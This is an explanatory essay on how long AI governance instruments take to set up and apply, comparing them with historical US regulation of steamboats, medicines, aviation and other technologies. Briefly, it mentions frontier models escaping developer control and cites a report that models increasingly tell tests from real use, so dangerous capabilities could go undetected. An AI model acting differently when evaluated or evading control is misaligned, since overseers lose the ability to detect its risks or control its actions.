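# How Much Warning Time AI Governance Instruments Need

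## The instruments and the time each one needs

AI governance is the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Governments worry that such models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their developers' control. Most proposals for dealing with these dangers use one or more of five instruments: licensing, compute thresholds, testing before release, liability and international agreements.

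Each of the five instruments takes time to create and more time to operate, while the models keep changing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. Capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. How much room they have to avoid both mistakes depends on how long the instruments take.

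### Five instruments

Under a licensing regime, a developer may not train or release certain models until a public authority gives permission. The authority sets the conditions, examines each application and can refuse it. The developer bears the burden of proof, as a drug company does when it wants to sell a new medicine. A draft US Senate bill comes close to this. It would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

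A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A legislature or regulator sets the threshold, and the developer must count the operations. The threshold's effect depends on the duties it triggers, which can range from notifying a regulator to obtaining a licence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fall in the middle of that range.

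Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. The developer's own staff can run the tests, or a government institute or private assessor can, in which case the developer must give them access and wait. A bad result has no legal consequence unless another rule attaches one. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a 2026 US executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release. The review window is 30 days and voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government has no authority to approve or block a launch. If Congress gave reviewers the power to block one, the same 30-day review would amount to a licensing procedure.

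Liability lets someone harmed by a model sue the developer, or the business that deployed the model, for compensation in court. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. No official has to approve anything beforehand. Developers are supposed to take care because they expect to pay compensation if they don't.

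In an international agreement, states make promises to one another about what they and their companies will do. Each state then has to keep its promises through domestic law, so an agreement usually depends on the other instruments. A treaty capping training compute, for example, would need a compute threshold in every member country and somebody to enforce it. The parties also need a way to verify that the others are complying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Binding agreements on AI are rare so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) refers to a single binding international treaty.

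### Four durations and a condition

Warning time is the time between the first evidence strong enough to move a government to act and the arrival of the capability or harm concerned. That evidence may come long after a few researchers are convinced, and nobody knows how long the warning time is until the capability or harm arrives. Warning time also shrinks if AI development speeds up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the case in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so in that case they would come too late if preparations began only once the capabilities had arrived.

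Set-up time runs from the decision to create an instrument to the day it first binds anyone. It includes drafting and passing the instrument, then hiring staff and writing guidance, and any grace period before the duties apply. Adopting a non-binding instrument does not end set-up time. Japan and Kenya, for example, have instruments in all four areas that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting), but none of those instruments is hard law. Of the jurisdictions in that study, only the European Union has binding law in all four areas that applies to AI regardless of sector. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which concerns robots, Liu (2026) similarly does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as a response.

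Time per use is how long it takes to apply the instrument once, for example to make one licence decision, run one model test or complete one lawsuit. Governments set up an instrument once, but they need the time per use again for every new model.

An instrument's useful life is how long it keeps covering what it was designed to cover as the technology changes, which can be much shorter than the time the law stays in force. A compute threshold, for example, covers fewer of the models it was meant for as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute.

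Write *W* for warning time, *S* for set-up time, *u* for one use and *L* for useful life, counted from the day the instrument first binds. Suppose the government decides on the day the warning begins. The instrument can then act before the harm only if

*S* + *u* ≤ *W*,

and it still fits the technology when the danger arrives only if

*S* + *L* ≥ *W*.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a warning comes 18 months before the harm. A testing regime that takes 12 months to set up and one month per test delivers its first result after 13 months, five months before the harm. Under a licensing statute that takes 30 months to set up and six months per decision, the licensing authority issues its first decision after 36 months, 18 months after the harm.

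The five spare months leave less margin than they appear to. If ministers delay the decision by six months, the first test result comes in month 19, one month late. A single team that runs month-long tests one after another can finish only six between month 12 and month 18, so if nine models are waiting, three go untested. If models change so much that the tests stop being informative after four months, they are no longer useful by month 16, and the last two months of the warning are uncovered. If the tests stay informative for 24 months, they last until month 36, when the licensing authority finishes its first case. A quick instrument may therefore be worth having even if it soon becomes outdated, provided that a slower one is already being built.

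Meeting the condition is necessary for prevention but far from sufficient, because a test can finish on time and still miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Liability fits the condition awkwardly, because a lawsuit ordinarily begins after somebody has been hurt. It can prevent a given harm only through deterrence, or through an earlier case about a smaller harm. For deterrence, the warning time must be long enough to set up the liability rule and for developers to change their conduct in response, but it doesn't have to include the lawsuit itself.

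### Late instruments and gradual harm

The inequality treats the harm as an event on a single date. Some of the dangers that worry governments would happen that way, but others would build up over years, and an instrument that takes effect late can still prevent much of the damage from those.

Even with the same two instruments and the same warning, the effect of an 18-month delay depends on how the harm is spread over time. Suppose the harm in the example begins in month 18 and continues at a constant rate for 60 months, and the licensing authority makes its first decision 18 months after the harm begins. If its decisions are fully effective from then on, the authority misses 18/60 of the harm, or 30 percent, and prevents the rest. If the harm per month instead grows in proportion to the time since it began, as might happen with a model whose use is spreading, the authority misses (18/60)²,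 or 9 percent. If all the harm falls in the first month, the authority prevents none of it.

Environmental regulation has often followed the gradual pattern. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how millions of dirty cars went onto the road before anyone started cleaning them up, and how controls then caught up. According to the article, this counts as a success only if the damage to nature in the meantime does not cause sudden collapse or become irreversible. The same condition applies to AI. Regulators can respond late to a steady rise in fraud, but they have much less room to do so after the release of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

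Even for gradual harm, the calculation above overstates the benefit of a late instrument because it assumes a control works as well in month 36 as it would have in month 18. By month 36, businesses may depend on the technology and resist any change to it.

### Friedman's three lags

Economists were dealing with slow policy long before AI. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman proposed a framework in which taxes and transfer payments would adjust to booms and slumps without officials having to decide anything. He argued for it partly on the grounds that policy responses are delayed, and he divided the total delay into three parts: the time it takes to recognize that action is needed, the time from then until action is taken, and the time until the action has an effect. Later writers often call these the recognition, decision and effect lags.

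Warning time begins when the recognition lag ends. If a danger builds for 12 months before a government is convinced by the evidence, and the harm comes 30 months after the danger began, the government has 18 months of warning. Better monitoring of AI development would lengthen the warning without making any instrument faster. Friedman accepted that the recognition lag could be negative if officials forecast accurately and acted before the need arose, but given economic forecasters' record, he thought it better to avoid forecasting and rely on prompt assessment of the current situation. That advice suits a slump, which a government can still shorten once it has started, but it is poorly suited to a sudden and irreversible harm, which can no longer be prevented by the time such an assessment shows it.

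The four durations separate the time a government spends deciding from set-up time, but Friedman's decision lag includes both. He recognized that deciding in advance removes only some of the delay. Even if officials had already agreed which tax to change, they would still have to inform taxpayers and collectors, adjust procedures and print new forms. Similarly, an AI regulator with a statute already drafted would still need to hire evaluators.

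The effect lag corresponds to time per use, plus the time developers take to change what they do. Friedman thought legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten it. He also suspected that a shorter decision lag tends to come with a longer effect lag, though he admitted that much of this was conjecture. Changes in government spending are slow to start but then affect the resources they employ almost at once, whereas a central bank can buy bonds immediately but may wait a long time for the economy to respond. AI instruments may involve a similar trade-off. Courts already exist, so a liability claim may need little set-up, but a contested case can take years. A licensing authority takes a long time to build but may then decide each application in months.

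Friedman's scheme does not directly include useful life, though he did worry about policies that outlast the conditions they were meant for. If lags are long and variable, a stimulus meant for a slump may take effect during the recovery and add to the fluctuations it was supposed to dampen. Similarly, an AI rule that takes effect after developers have moved to other methods can burden models that pose little danger and miss the dangerous ones.

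Liu recently proposed a similar division. The observational lag is the time before governments can see how a technology is being used, the institutional lag is the time they then take to respond, and the distributive lag is the time help takes to reach the workers and regions that need it. Liu also urges caution in measuring these lags, because if reporting covers only a small share of deployments, officials may respond promptly to everything they can see and still be far behind.

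### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Set-up time, treated so far as a fixed number, may in practice depend on when a government starts. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of science and technology David Collingridge, describes what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, control is possible, but too little is known about its harms to justify it. In his shorter version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

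Set-up, one of the four durations, is short in the years before the warning begins and longer once the warning is running. This is partly because, as a technology spreads, more companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it unchanged, and they can use lawyers and votes to resist regulation. The testing regime described earlier needed 12 months to set up. If the government hesitates for six months, and opponents use that time to organise and delay the law by a further three months, the first result arrives in month 22, nine months later than if the government had acted at once.

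Some technologies have been regulated well since 1980, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains these successes by looking at knowledge and control separately. When a new technology harms people through well-understood mechanisms, such as smoke from combustion, regulators know early what to look for. Control is comparatively easy when a risk, even one that is hard to calculate, is concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators, as with nuclear power. The article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the difficult cases. General-purpose AI seems to be a difficult case for knowledge and a mixed one for control. Only a few companies train frontier models, which makes control easier, but the models reach very large numbers of users soon after release.

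Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite his dilemma constantly and engage much less with the remedies he proposed. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on any one of them, and to prefer decisions that they can easily correct when they turn out wrong. In AI law, if a regulator can correct a threshold or a test without returning to the legislature, the first version does not have to stay useful for as long.

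The pacing problem is a related idea from legal scholarship. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Collingridge's dilemma, by contrast, would arise even for a technology that developed slowly, because people learn about harms through use and use creates dependence. Rapid development shortens both the warning and the useful life, while set-up time stays the same or grows.

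The standard treatment is Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In the introduction, Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is quickly moving away from the concepts in the rules. The snapshot can be out of date before the law exists. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still fighting over rules for such models in the last weeks of 2023, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Emborg sees two ways to close the gap, either speeding up oversight or slowing down the development or deployment of the technology. She concentrates on faster oversight because it is less controversial, but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss slowing down without considering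 it.

Some writers doubt that the gap is a problem. Adam Thierer, writing in The Bridge (2018), suggests that many advocates of innovation will see a "pacing benefit", since slow regulators have less chance to hold back useful products, and he broadly agrees with them. One of his examples is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft, which dragged on into the 2000s while rival web browsers emerged without help from a court. The example supports his view for harms that competition can cure, but it is weak evidence about dangers that competition makes worse, such as a race to release models before anyone has tested them. Thierer also accepts that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

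In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI governance, one expert called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", because rules set expectations that new technologies have to meet. A general duty not to endanger the public can apply to a model that nobody had imagined when the law passed. Such broad wording keeps a law useful for longer, but leaves developers and courts to work out what it requires. AEI defends mandatory transparency on related grounds, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

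A difference in speed does not by itself show that governance has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. It points out that safeguards may keep an adequate margin while this gap widens, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Whether an instrument is too slow depends on the particular danger and how much warning that danger gives.

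## How quickly governments regulated earlier technologies

In the seven US cases below, the first binding national rule on a dangerous technology came between five weeks and about 13 years after the trigger. The trigger is the event that led the government to act or, for hacking, the point by which the problem was obvious. Rules are dated to when they were signed, approved or issued, unless the table gives another date. Whether a rule worked is a matter of judgement, except for steamboats, where economists have estimated the effect.

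| Case | Trigger | First binding national rule | First rule that worked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | *Moselle* explosion, 25 April 1838 | Act of 7 July 1838 | Act of 30 August 1852 | 10 weeks to the first act, 14 years to the second |
| Civil aviation | Military air crashes and the row over them, September 1925 | Regulations of 31 December 1926, under the Air Commerce Act | Probably the same, once enforcement began in 1927 | 15 months |
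| Untested medicines | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, reported 11 October 1937 | Act of 25 June 1938 | The same | 8 months |
| Atomic energy | Bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Act of 1 August 1946 | The same, in effect from 1 January 1947 | 12 months to signature, 17 to effect |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' moratorium letter, July 1974 | Research guidelines of 23 June 1976 | The same, for government-funded laboratories | 23 months |
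| Telephone and computer hacking | Devices for free calls in circulation by 1971 | Federal computer-crime law of 1984 | Unclear; large-scale enforcement from 1990 | 13 years to the law, 19 to enforcement |
| Flash crash | Share prices collapse and recover, 6 May 2010 | Trading halts approved 10 June 2010 | Possibly the halts, which price bands later replaced | 5 weeks |

### Three steamboat acts

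Steamboats were the first technology Congress regulated, and it needed three attempts. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* ran on the Hudson in 1807, and boilers were soon exploding on rivers across the country. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. The *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, but the only result was a House bill for an inquiry, and the bill did not pass. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry.

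Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and several states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each covered only travel within one state. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, a federal law faced opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and serious doubts about whether the Constitution allowed such interference with private property. Legislators had personal reasons to act. According to a history on the U.S. Department of Defense website, explosions killed three congressmen and a senator between 1831 and 1838.

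The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. The House then passed the bill, and it became law 73 days after the explosion. The law was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, Congress gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each inspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on lessons for AI regulation, blames the vague standards partly on haste and partly on Congress's ignorance of the subject. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stricter act 33 days later. It required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and let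 them license pilots and engineers.

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the laws reduced explosions on the western rivers. Using yearly data from 1825 to 1860, they regressed the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles on time, the average age of the boats, how crowded they were, and a variable that switches from zero to one when a law takes effect. The 1838 act never had a statistically significant effect. The 1852 act had a coefficient of −1.049, which means explosions ran roughly 65 percent below the rate the other variables would predict. This estimate rests on only 36 yearly observations. A switch in 1854 or 1856 also gives a significant but weaker result, so the data do not date the change exactly. Many boats had also just adopted a pump that kept water flowing into the boilers at the dock, where most explosions happened.

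Steamboats had been getting safer without an effective law. The explosion rate fell from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, but traffic grew so fast that the deaths continued. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' yearly death rates by their traffic figures gives about 1,560 deaths from explosions between 1839 and 1852, while the ineffective law was in force. A better law that prevented 65 percent of those deaths would have saved about 1,000 people. This rough estimate suggests how many lives can be lost when a government passes an ineffective law quickly and then takes 14 years to fix it.

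The worst disaster came in April 1865, when the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and more than 1,700 people died. Lindsey argues that existing law already prohibited much of what went wrong, but nobody enforced it consistently. Congress put the inspectors under a central authority in February 1871, nearly six years after the explosion, and Lindsey regards this as the reform that finally solved the problem. The regression suggests that the 1852 act had already made boilers safer, so the 1871 act probably mattered more for enforcement and overcrowding.

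### Bills that were already waiting

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspectors across the country but little power over dangerous medicines. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Doctors reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the FDA learned of them on 14 October. It assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the mixture. With local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* reports 105 deaths.

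Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA already existed and responded within days, but it could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

The new law took eight months. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, and the public outcry got it through. The outcry also led Congress to strengthen the bill by requiring manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. Ballentine credits the hastily added safety requirement with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster like Germany's about 25 years later. The thalidomide scare pushed another pending drug bill into law in 1962.

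Atomic energy regulation also began with a draft, but the draft helped less. A government advisory committee had drafted a bill soon after the war ended, and on 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Many Manhattan Project scientists objected. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress, and eventually Truman, turned against the bill because it gave the military too much control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute on 20 December, and Truman signed the final act on 1 August 1946. The new civilian commission took over on 1 January 1947, according to FRASER's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

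Those 17 months posed less danger than a similar delay over a private technology would. The Army already had the plants, equipment and staff, so Congress was deciding which part of the government should control them. If a legislature takes 17 months to regulate AI companies, the companies control their models in the meantime.

### Agencies that did not need a new law

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly rebounded. The stock exchanges already had rules for halting the whole market, but only if the index fell at least 10 percent, and its largest drop that day was a little over 9 percent. Some individual stocks traded at absurd prices. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, drew up a rule to pause trading in a stock everywhere for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The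 SEC (2010), the federal stock-market regulator, approved the rule on 10 June and expected the exchanges to start applying it the next day.

The SEC was able to approve trading halts within five weeks of the Flash Crash because the first rule did very little. It covered only S&P 500 stocks and was a pilot due to expire in December. In September the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000 index and some funds. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reports that two years after the first halts, the commission approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a set price band. The halts did not restrict high-frequency trading itself. Firms had been trading that way on a large scale since about 2005, and in 2012 Congress had still passed no law to restrict it.

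Recombinant DNA is the only case in the table in which the authorities acted before anyone was known to have been hurt. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions matched to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

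The NIH took 23 months to issue its guidelines, which is slow for an agency that didn't need a statute, but researchers were limiting their experiments in the meantime, first under the moratorium and then under the Asilomar precautions. The NIH could make the guidelines binding by attaching them to grants, but companies that took no NIH money could ignore them. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. No accident followed, so it is hard to tell whether the guidelines prevented one or the experiments were fairly safe anyway. The NIH leaned towards thinking the experiments were fairly safe and began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978.

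### Hacking

Telephone hackers, or "phreakers", worked out in the 1960s how to imitate the tones that controlled long-distance calls. By 1971 Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who later founded Apple, were selling "blue boxes" that produced the tones automatically. Prosecutors could use the general wire fraud law, but they brought few cases, partly because the police lacked expertise. Congress passed a specific computer-crime law in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. Serious enforcement is usually dated to Operation Sundevil, the Secret Service raids of 1990.

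The losses fell mostly on telephone companies and came in small amounts. No single hack shocked the public as the *Moselle* did, and the offenders were scattered individuals whom no regulator could convene. No existing federal agency was responsible for computer security in general. Hacking therefore lacked most of the factors that sped up regulation in the other cases, and it took the longest to regulate.

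### When to start the clock

The aviation entry in the table starts in September 1925, but other reasonable starting points give very different answers. The Wright brothers first flew on 17 December 1903. Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash on 17 September 1908, according to Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge*. More than one rule could also count as the first. Connecticut's aviation law took effect on 8 June 1911, according to New England Aviation History's *Connecticut’s Laws Pertaining To Airships & Airplanes*. During the First World War, the federal government licensed civilian fliers under a proclamation of 28 February 1918, which lapsed in July 1919, according to aiREFORM's copy of an official chronology.

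| Years from | to first state law, 1911 | to wartime licences, 1918 | to peacetime federal regulations, 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 7.5 | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| First death in a crash, 1908 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 18.3 |

US airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. If mass use began in 1929, federal regulation preceded it by about three years. The timing also differed between countries, since Britain had national rules by 1920.

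For much of those 23 years there was little civil aviation to regulate, and a single death on a military demonstration flight was weak grounds for a federal law. The case was stronger by the early 1920s, but several bills still failed. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* attributes the failures to indifference, a divided aviation lobby, postwar suspicion of aircraft manufacturers, and fears for states' rights. The situation changed in 1925, when an airmail law drew large investors into the industry. Then a naval airship crashed, a seaplane went missing, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect.

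The government then moved quickly. President Coolidge appointed a board under his friend Dwight Morrow, which first met on 27 September 1925 and published its report just over a month later. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The first regulations under the act came on 31 December, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the FAA, the present US aviation regulator. They required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate commerce. According to another FAA history, the new office did not start enforcing them until 22 March 1927 and gave enforcement little attention at first.

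The regulatory lag was therefore 23 years from the invention, while set-up took about 15 months from the board's first meeting. Someone planning for AI needs both figures. The 15 months is a guide to how long an instrument takes once a government has decided to build one. The 23 years mostly reflects how long it took for anyone in power to want regulation, so it would be a poor estimate of the time needed to write and staff a new regime.

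### Why some responses were faster

Speed seems to have depended most on whether an existing agency had the authority to act. The SEC acted in five weeks because it could approve a rule without going to Congress, and the FDA began recovering the elixir within days. Where an agency lacked authority over part of the problem, as the NIH did over private companies, that part stayed unregulated.

Visible disasters helped regulation most when a bill was already far advanced. The drug bill sat in Congress for five years, then passed within eight months of a disaster. The Senate had also passed its steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded. Disasters achieved less when there was no such bill. After the 1824 explosion, even a proposal for an inquiry failed, and after the 1830 explosion, the Treasury paid for research but Congress passed no safety law. A draft can still fail if important groups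 dislike its contents, as Truman found in 1945, so a bill that people have already debated is more useful than one that has only been drafted.

The evidence on the number of actors is harder to interpret. In the fast cases without a long-stalled bill, only a handful of exchanges, a few hundred laboratories or one wartime project had to change what they did. But the flash crash and recombinant DNA cases also had a capable agency, and seven cases are too few to separate the effect of having one from the effect of having few actors. Steamboats had many owners and medicines had many makers, and Congress still acted within months once it had both a disaster and a bill.

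A fifth explanation, which may matter as much as these four, is that the people facing regulation often wanted it. People with commercial interests in aviation pressed for federal safety standards because they thought the industry needed them. The exchanges wrote the trading halts themselves, and the biologists asked for their own moratorium. Western steamboat owners supported changing the inspection system in 1852, partly so that the government would pay for it. In exchange, they got Congress to drop an 1838 rule that treated a boiler explosion as evidence of negligence. Lindsey describes a similar bargain in the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The largest meatpackers came to support it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had damaged public trust, on condition that taxpayers bore the cost. AI companies might also speed up legislation by supporting it, and ask for something in return.

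### Missing cases and the Red Flag Acts

Lists like this one make governments look quicker than they are, because they match each law to the disaster that preceded it. If we start instead from the five steamboat disasters described above, the next federal safety act came about 14 years after the *Aetna*, eight years after the *Helen McGregor*, ten weeks after the *Moselle*, five weeks after the *Henry Clay* and six years after the *Sultana*. The median wait is six years, compared with the ten weeks shown in the table.

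A list of laws omits technologies that were never regulated. In a hypothetical set of nine technologies, governments regulate four after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and the other five remain unregulated after 20. The average lag for the four regulated technologies is five years, but the median for all nine is more than 20. Some of the five may have been harmless and needed no rule, but a list of laws cannot show how many.

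Memorable disasters also distort which dangers get attention, an effect Langlois and colleagues call the "bias of the spectacular". They estimate that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was of the same order as the risk of car travel for most of the twentieth century, and note that Congress responded to individual explosions while the rate was falling. Lawmakers may take much longer to act on a danger that kills the same number of people gradually.

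A list of slow regulation can also easily omit early regulation that did harm. The usual example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the Red Flag Acts. As Lindsey describes it, the act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons, which had already been involved in fatal accidents on narrow roads. Horse-carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, had lobbied for strict limits. Because the act covered every vehicle not pulled by an animal, it also applied to the much lighter petrol cars that appeared in the 1880s. Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896, when it also raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

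Many commentators have blamed these laws for Britain's loss of an early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States. Lindsey reports the claim but does not try to prove it. The strongest version is doubtful, because petrol cars existed for only about the last ten of the act's 31 years. The damage to steam vehicles is easier to believe, since a vehicle limited to walking pace is of little use for travel. Critics were ridiculing the limits by the 1870s, but Parliament took another 20 years or so to drop them. A fixed speed limit may have been a defensible guess in 1865, but someone needed the power to change it as vehicles improved.

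## How long AI laws have taken to pass and apply

A law usually goes through five stages. Someone publishes a proposal, a legislature or regulator adopts it, officials or standards bodies work out the details, the duties begin to apply, and an authority enforces them for the first time. Set-up time ends when the first duties apply. Few AI laws have reached that point, so the much longer record of ordinary rule-making is a useful baseline.

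### Rule-making by US agencies

Congress often leaves the details of a statute to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took 93 months on average from announcing work on a standard to issuing the final rule, and only 39 of those months came after it published a draft. Individual standards took from 15 months to about 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the long timelines on extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts.

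The average leaves out unfinished standards. In 2012, OSHA was still working on a silica standard it had begun in 1997 and a beryllium standard it had begun in 2000.

Deadlines seem to speed up standards. Congress or a court set time limits for nine of the 58 standards, which took 55 months on average, implying about 100 months for the rest. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment. OSHA could issue emergency temporary standards faster, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to compile. For urgent hazards it relied partly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised dangers. In 2009 it enforced that duty against a retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death.

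Many legal scholars believe that procedure has badly slowed US agencies since the mid-1970s, a claim known as the ossification thesis. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against the rules that the Interior Department put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976, the department finalised about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of the draft and 90 percent within a year. From 1976 onwards, it finalised about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of its rules took five years or more, and Yackee and Yackee consider the evidence of a serious problem fairly weak. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also largely contradicted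 the thesis. The law professor Richard Pierce disagrees, arguing in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (GW Regulatory Studies Center) that the people who know particular agencies best regard ossification as the source of many serious problems.

The OSHA and Interior figures probably overstate the difference in speed between the two agencies. GAO counted only significant standards and measured from when OSHA announced the work. Yackee and Yackee also counted routine rules, measured from the draft, and left out the roughly 12 percent of proposals that the department never finalised. But even measured from the draft, OSHA's standards took an average of 39 months. After 1974, Interior's Fish and Wildlife Service finalised nearly all its other rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of its endangered-species rules, which can involve complex science and political controversy. A rule on dangerous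 AI capabilities would probably also be slow.

An agency may also wait a long time before drafting a rule. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) reports that the median time from statute to draft rule at the Interior Department was just over a year when Congress expressly told the department to issue a rule, and many years when Congress granted broader authority. Congress may give direct orders mainly on matters that are urgent or easy, so the wording probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, an express instruction is easy to include in an AI statute.

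### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. It also puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
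|---|---|---|
| European Commission publishes its proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Final text published | 12 July 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply, without fines | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
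| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) |

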